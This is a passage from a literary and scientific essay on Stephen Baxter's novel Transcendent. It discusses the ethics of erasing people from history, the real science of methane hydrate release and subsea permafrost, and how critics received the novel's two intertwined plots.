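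Most of us would put these the other way round. Murder wrongs somebody, while a couple who decide against having a child seem to wrong no one. This reflects the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. The killing deprives A of a net 30 units and C of 25, although it spares B 10. If none of them had ever lived, their absence would be bad for nobody. Parfit thought it defensible to say that we benefit people by causing them to exist, but it is hard to say who misses out when we don't. In a footnote, Smart wondered whether it was wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", and admitted that the metaphysics of the feeling that it was were odd.

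Erasing Poole would be much closer to killing him than to never conceiving him. A couple deciding whether to conceive have no child to consult, but Poole exists when the Transcendence makes its decision, has a life to lose, and can say that he wants to keep it. Erasure would also take away the fifty-two years he had already lived, which killing would not. The person-affecting intuition therefore does not seem to excuse the Transcendence, even though there would be no victims after the erasure.

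## What does the climate story add, and do the two stories work together?

Before Alia came for him, Poole had been working on a system to keep methane hydrates frozen. After asking the Transcendence to stop trying to repair old disasters, he returns to his own time and completes the system to prevent a new one.

### A world that has already cut back

People in 2047 have given up a lot. Carmakers have almost stopped making cars, public transport runs on hydrogen, and only the very rich fly. Even so, the oceans have become dead zones, and rising seas and violent weather have driven millions of people from their homes. Dempster says governments are at least treating the symptoms of the Die-back. Poole's early complacency is understandable, because people who have made such sacrifices can easily believe they have done enough.

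In the 1999 interview on his official website, Stephen Baxter said that population, food production and water use were all heading the wrong way, and that the next century was "probably the bottleneck". If humanity got through it and began to reach out into space, he saw no limit to what might follow. The novel sets Poole's story during that bottleneck and Alia's half a million years later.

Poole wants to know whether the Siberian explosion that injured his son Tom was a freak accident. With help from Gea, an artificial sentience, he discovers that if all the frozen gas escaped, it could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. This would repeat the Permian extinction, which killed most marine species about 252 million years ago. Tom, John and the elderly George join him to work on the problem, and a maverick geoengineering company funds the work. Poole designs an underground refrigeration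 system, but terrorists bomb the project before he can finish it.

The danger from methane is heat, since it is a greenhouse gas and not a poison, and even the Permian extinction left enough survivors to repopulate the planet. Penguin Random House nevertheless describes the threat as "toxic gases" that could "destroy all life on Earth".

### How real is the threat?

Methane hydrate is mostly water, frozen into tiny cages that hold methane and stay intact only at low temperature and high pressure. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Gas Hydrate Breakdown Unlikely to Cause Massive Greenhouse Gas Release* (2017), these conditions exist mostly in the seabed, under at least 300 to 500 metres of water, and in and beneath permafrost, the permanently frozen ground of the far north.

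If the hydrate warms or the pressure on it falls, the cages break down, and a cubic metre of hydrate releases about 160 cubic metres of gas. Under frozen ground, this gas can build up enough pressure to burst out, which makes Tom's accident the most believable part of the plot. In 2014, nine years after the novel came out, a deep new crater was discovered on the Yamal Peninsula in Siberia, and researchers have since found others. Most explanations involve gas that collected under the permafrost until it exploded, though the gas may not have come from hydrates.

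The larger danger also had some scientific basis when Baxter was writing. *Methane hydrate stability and anthropogenic climate change*, a 2007 paper, estimates that if a tenth of the methane in hydrates reached the air within a few years, it would affect the Earth's heat balance as much as a tenfold increase in carbon dioxide. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by roughly 3°C, and a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the equivalent warming would be about 10°C. Also in 2007, the *Fourth Assessment Report* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, treated methane from hydrates and permafrost as a potential threshold for abrupt climate change.

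The trouble with this scenario is the speed of the release. Methane lasts only about twelve years in the air before it turns into carbon dioxide, which traps much less heat, tonne for tonne. If the same amount escaped evenly over a thousand years, the air would hold only about the last twelve years' worth at any one time:

12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2% of the total

A slow release is also much more likely. According to the 2007 paper, most hydrate lies deep in soils and ocean sediments. Heat takes about 300 years to spread through 100 metres of sediment, and the time grows with the square of the depth, so 300 metres would take nearly 3,000 years. Hydrate also absorbs heat as it melts, which slows the release further.

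The geophysicist Carolyn Ruppel and the oceanographer John Kessler reviewed the research on undersea hydrates. In Eos' *Could Subsea Methane Hydrates Be a Warming Tipping Point*, they say hydrate is certainly breaking down in some places, mostly on the shallow shelves of the Arctic Ocean and on continental slopes where the water has warmed. But they have found no evidence so far of a tipping point. USGS, reporting on its review with the University of Rochester, also considers a massive release to the atmosphere unlikely. Microbes in the seabed and the water consume much of the methane on its way up.

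The Arctic shelves come closest to what Poole fears. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Experts Estimate of Carbon Emissions from Subsea Permafrost* reports an estimate that the frozen ground under the sea holds 45 billion tonnes of methane and 560 billion tonnes of carbon in organic matter. The atmosphere now contains only about 5 billion tonnes of methane. Yet the experts quoted in Live Science's *'Zombie' greenhouse gas lurks in permafrost beneath the Arctic Ocean* expect emissions to increase over some 300 years, not as a "methane bomb". If all 45 billion tonnes reached the air evenly over that period, they would add 150 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what all sources emit today. That figure could be too low because it leaves out any new methane from the organic matter, or too high because it assumes that microbes consume none of the existing methane. Such a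 release would make global warming considerably worse but would not come close to causing a Permian extinction.

Liu, Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Increase in physical and economic risks induced by permafrost thaw*, find that the risks from gradual permafrost thaw closely follow global warming, while abrupt thaw mainly affects the worst outcomes. Forecasts that leave out permafrost may therefore underestimate how severe the outcomes could be. On Svalbard, north of Norway, researchers have found hundreds of places where methane escapes into the fjords. AlphaGalileo's *Methane beneath Svalbard may be an underestimated climate risk* explains that the gas bubbles up freely because the fjords have no permafrost "lid". This supports Poole's idea that keeping the ground frozen would keep gas in.

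Engineers already do this on a small scale. The Trans-Alaska Pipeline has more than 100,000 heat pipes that draw warmth out of the permafrost so that its supports don't sink. But the permafrost under the Arctic seas covers about two million square kilometres. Poole would need 20 billion pipes to put one in every ten-metre square, and they would have to work for as long as the world stayed warm. He would need far fewer if he cooled only the most dangerous spots.

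Cutting emissions early would be a better remedy. According to Live Science, subsea permafrost would release four times as much greenhouse gas if human emissions rose throughout this century as it would if they soon began to fall and reached net zero by 2100. Poole, like the governments of his day, is treating a symptom, but by 2047 it is too late to act early.

Baxter seems to see building as the natural response to such a threat. In an essay about fictional floods on his official website, he points out that Noah responded to the Flood with technology. Earlier hunter-gatherers would have walked away from the water, but Noah's people were farmers with a livelihood to save, so he built something, "just as we would today".

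### Preventing and repairing

The two stories can be read together as a contrast between preventing harm and repairing it. The Redemption is for people who have already suffered, while Poole is trying to spare people a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If he succeeds, nobody will need to compensate them for it or ask their forgiveness.

Poole can also run a trial, see what goes wrong and change the design. The Transcendence cannot safely experiment on the past, because even a small change could replace everyone born later.

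However, the two projects are less different than they look. A mind that can change the past can prevent the Black Death just as Poole can prevent a release of methane, so the Transcendence could argue that it is not too late for its project either. Poole's project also affects who will exist. By Parfit's reasoning, a climate catastrophe would change which people are born a century or two later.

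But Poole takes nothing from the people who would have been born into the ruined world when he averts it, because they have never lived. The Transcendence would replace people who have already had lives, and one of them has come to object. Alia complicates this a little, because for her the people of 2100 are as real as Poole and have been dead almost as long. However, humanity evidently survived the bottleneck in her history, so Poole's success is presumably already part of it and removes nobody.

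### A warning or a story?

Hachette's page for the novel calls it "a cautionary tale" whose near-future half "carries a terrible warning". But when Vector asked Baxter in 2010 whether his later books about drastic environmental change were environmentalist, he said he hoped none of his books were "'-ist' books" and that fiction was about "reflection, feeling, not didacticism". He was talking about *Flood* and *Ark*, whose characters never learn whether people caused the disaster, and about *Northland*, a series that begins in the Stone Age. In *Transcendent*, people did cause the environmental damage, so readers are bound to draw a lesson whether or not Baxter meant to teach one.

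The novel's more obvious lessons are about engineering. Dempster complains that Baxter explains the geology by putting his characters in a meeting room with at least one person who needs things explained. He says this works but finds the prose "functional rather than electrifying". Baxter told Vector that people cannot "feel the truth" of science unless someone can tell a story about it. By that test, Tom's injury does more than the meetings to make the hydrates matter.

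### Do the halves fit together?

Baxter said in 1999 that publishers wanted science fiction that newcomers could follow, and that a good way to write it was to start with the near future and move on from there. But *Transcendent* keeps returning to the near future, so Poole's half has to hold the reader's interest to the end.

Dempster thinks the two stories work together. He says Poole has "all the makings of a spectacularly dull leading man", but finds his ordinariness a perfect counterweight to the wild speculation in Alia's chapters. He thinks it also makes stranger characters such as Gea and Rosa easier to believe in. He is less happy with Poole's brother John, whom he finds two-dimensional, and with gadgets that Baxter includes for their own sake. Overall, he thinks Baxter succeeds at most of the many things he attempts.

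Gary K. Wolfe, whom Baxter once named as probably his favourite critic, is less convinced. In his Vector essay he calls the novel's Michael Poole the most humanly complex yet, but he finds the way *Coalescent* and *Transcendent* connect the domestic and the cosmic "somewhat forced and schematic". He prefers Baxter's short story "Last Contact" (2007), in which a single event threatens both a family and the cosmos. A mother and daughter chat in a suburban garden about weeds and an early Christmas while the universe is tearing apart.

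*Transcendent* has no such event. The methane and the Redemption are separate problems, and Poole could have met the Transcendence even if the hydrates had been safe. The plots meet at the trial of the refrigeration system, where everyone sees Morag's apparition, but she could have appeared to them anywhere. Wolfe's criticism is fair as far as the plot goes. The two halves are more closely connected as arguments, since Poole's work shows what someone can do about suffering without changing the past.

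Other critics have been kinder. Penguin Random House's site quotes *Locus* as saying that the halves "combine effectively", though publishers choose favorable quotes. Adam Roberts, a critic and friend of Baxter's, wrote in *Strange Horizons* that the novel had seemed "so effective a copestone" that he wondered what a fourth book could add. The novel was one of twelve finalists for the 2006 John W. Campbell Memorial Award for best science fiction novel, which went to Robert J. Sawyer's *Mindscan*.

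The underlying difficulty, Roberts writes in Vector, is that a writer who concentrates on cosmic stretches of time gives readers nowhere to direct their sympathy, but one who concentrates on a few people loses the sense of wonder. The blogger at siderite.dev felt that *Transcendent* failed to engage his sympathy at either scale. He quotes the saying, which he attributes to Stalin, that one death is a tragedy and a million a statistic, and insists that nobody cares about redeeming humanity's sins or stabilising hydrates.

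Witnessing seems to answer this complaint, because each person follows one life instead of contemplating billions. Readers of the novel are in a similar position to Alia, and are supposed to approach the suffering of the past through Poole. This only works for readers who care about him. The blogger did not, partly because he thought other people's actions and ideas drove Poole more than Poole's own did.

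At Boundary's Edge, which gave the novel four out of five in 2026, thinks the split narrative pays off by the end. It finds the climate story depressing because Baxter's moderately near future is now very near and humans have kept making the climate worse. It doubts we will have someone like Poole to help save us. The hydrates look less likely to cause a sudden catastrophe than they did in 2005, but rising seas will still drive people from their homes.
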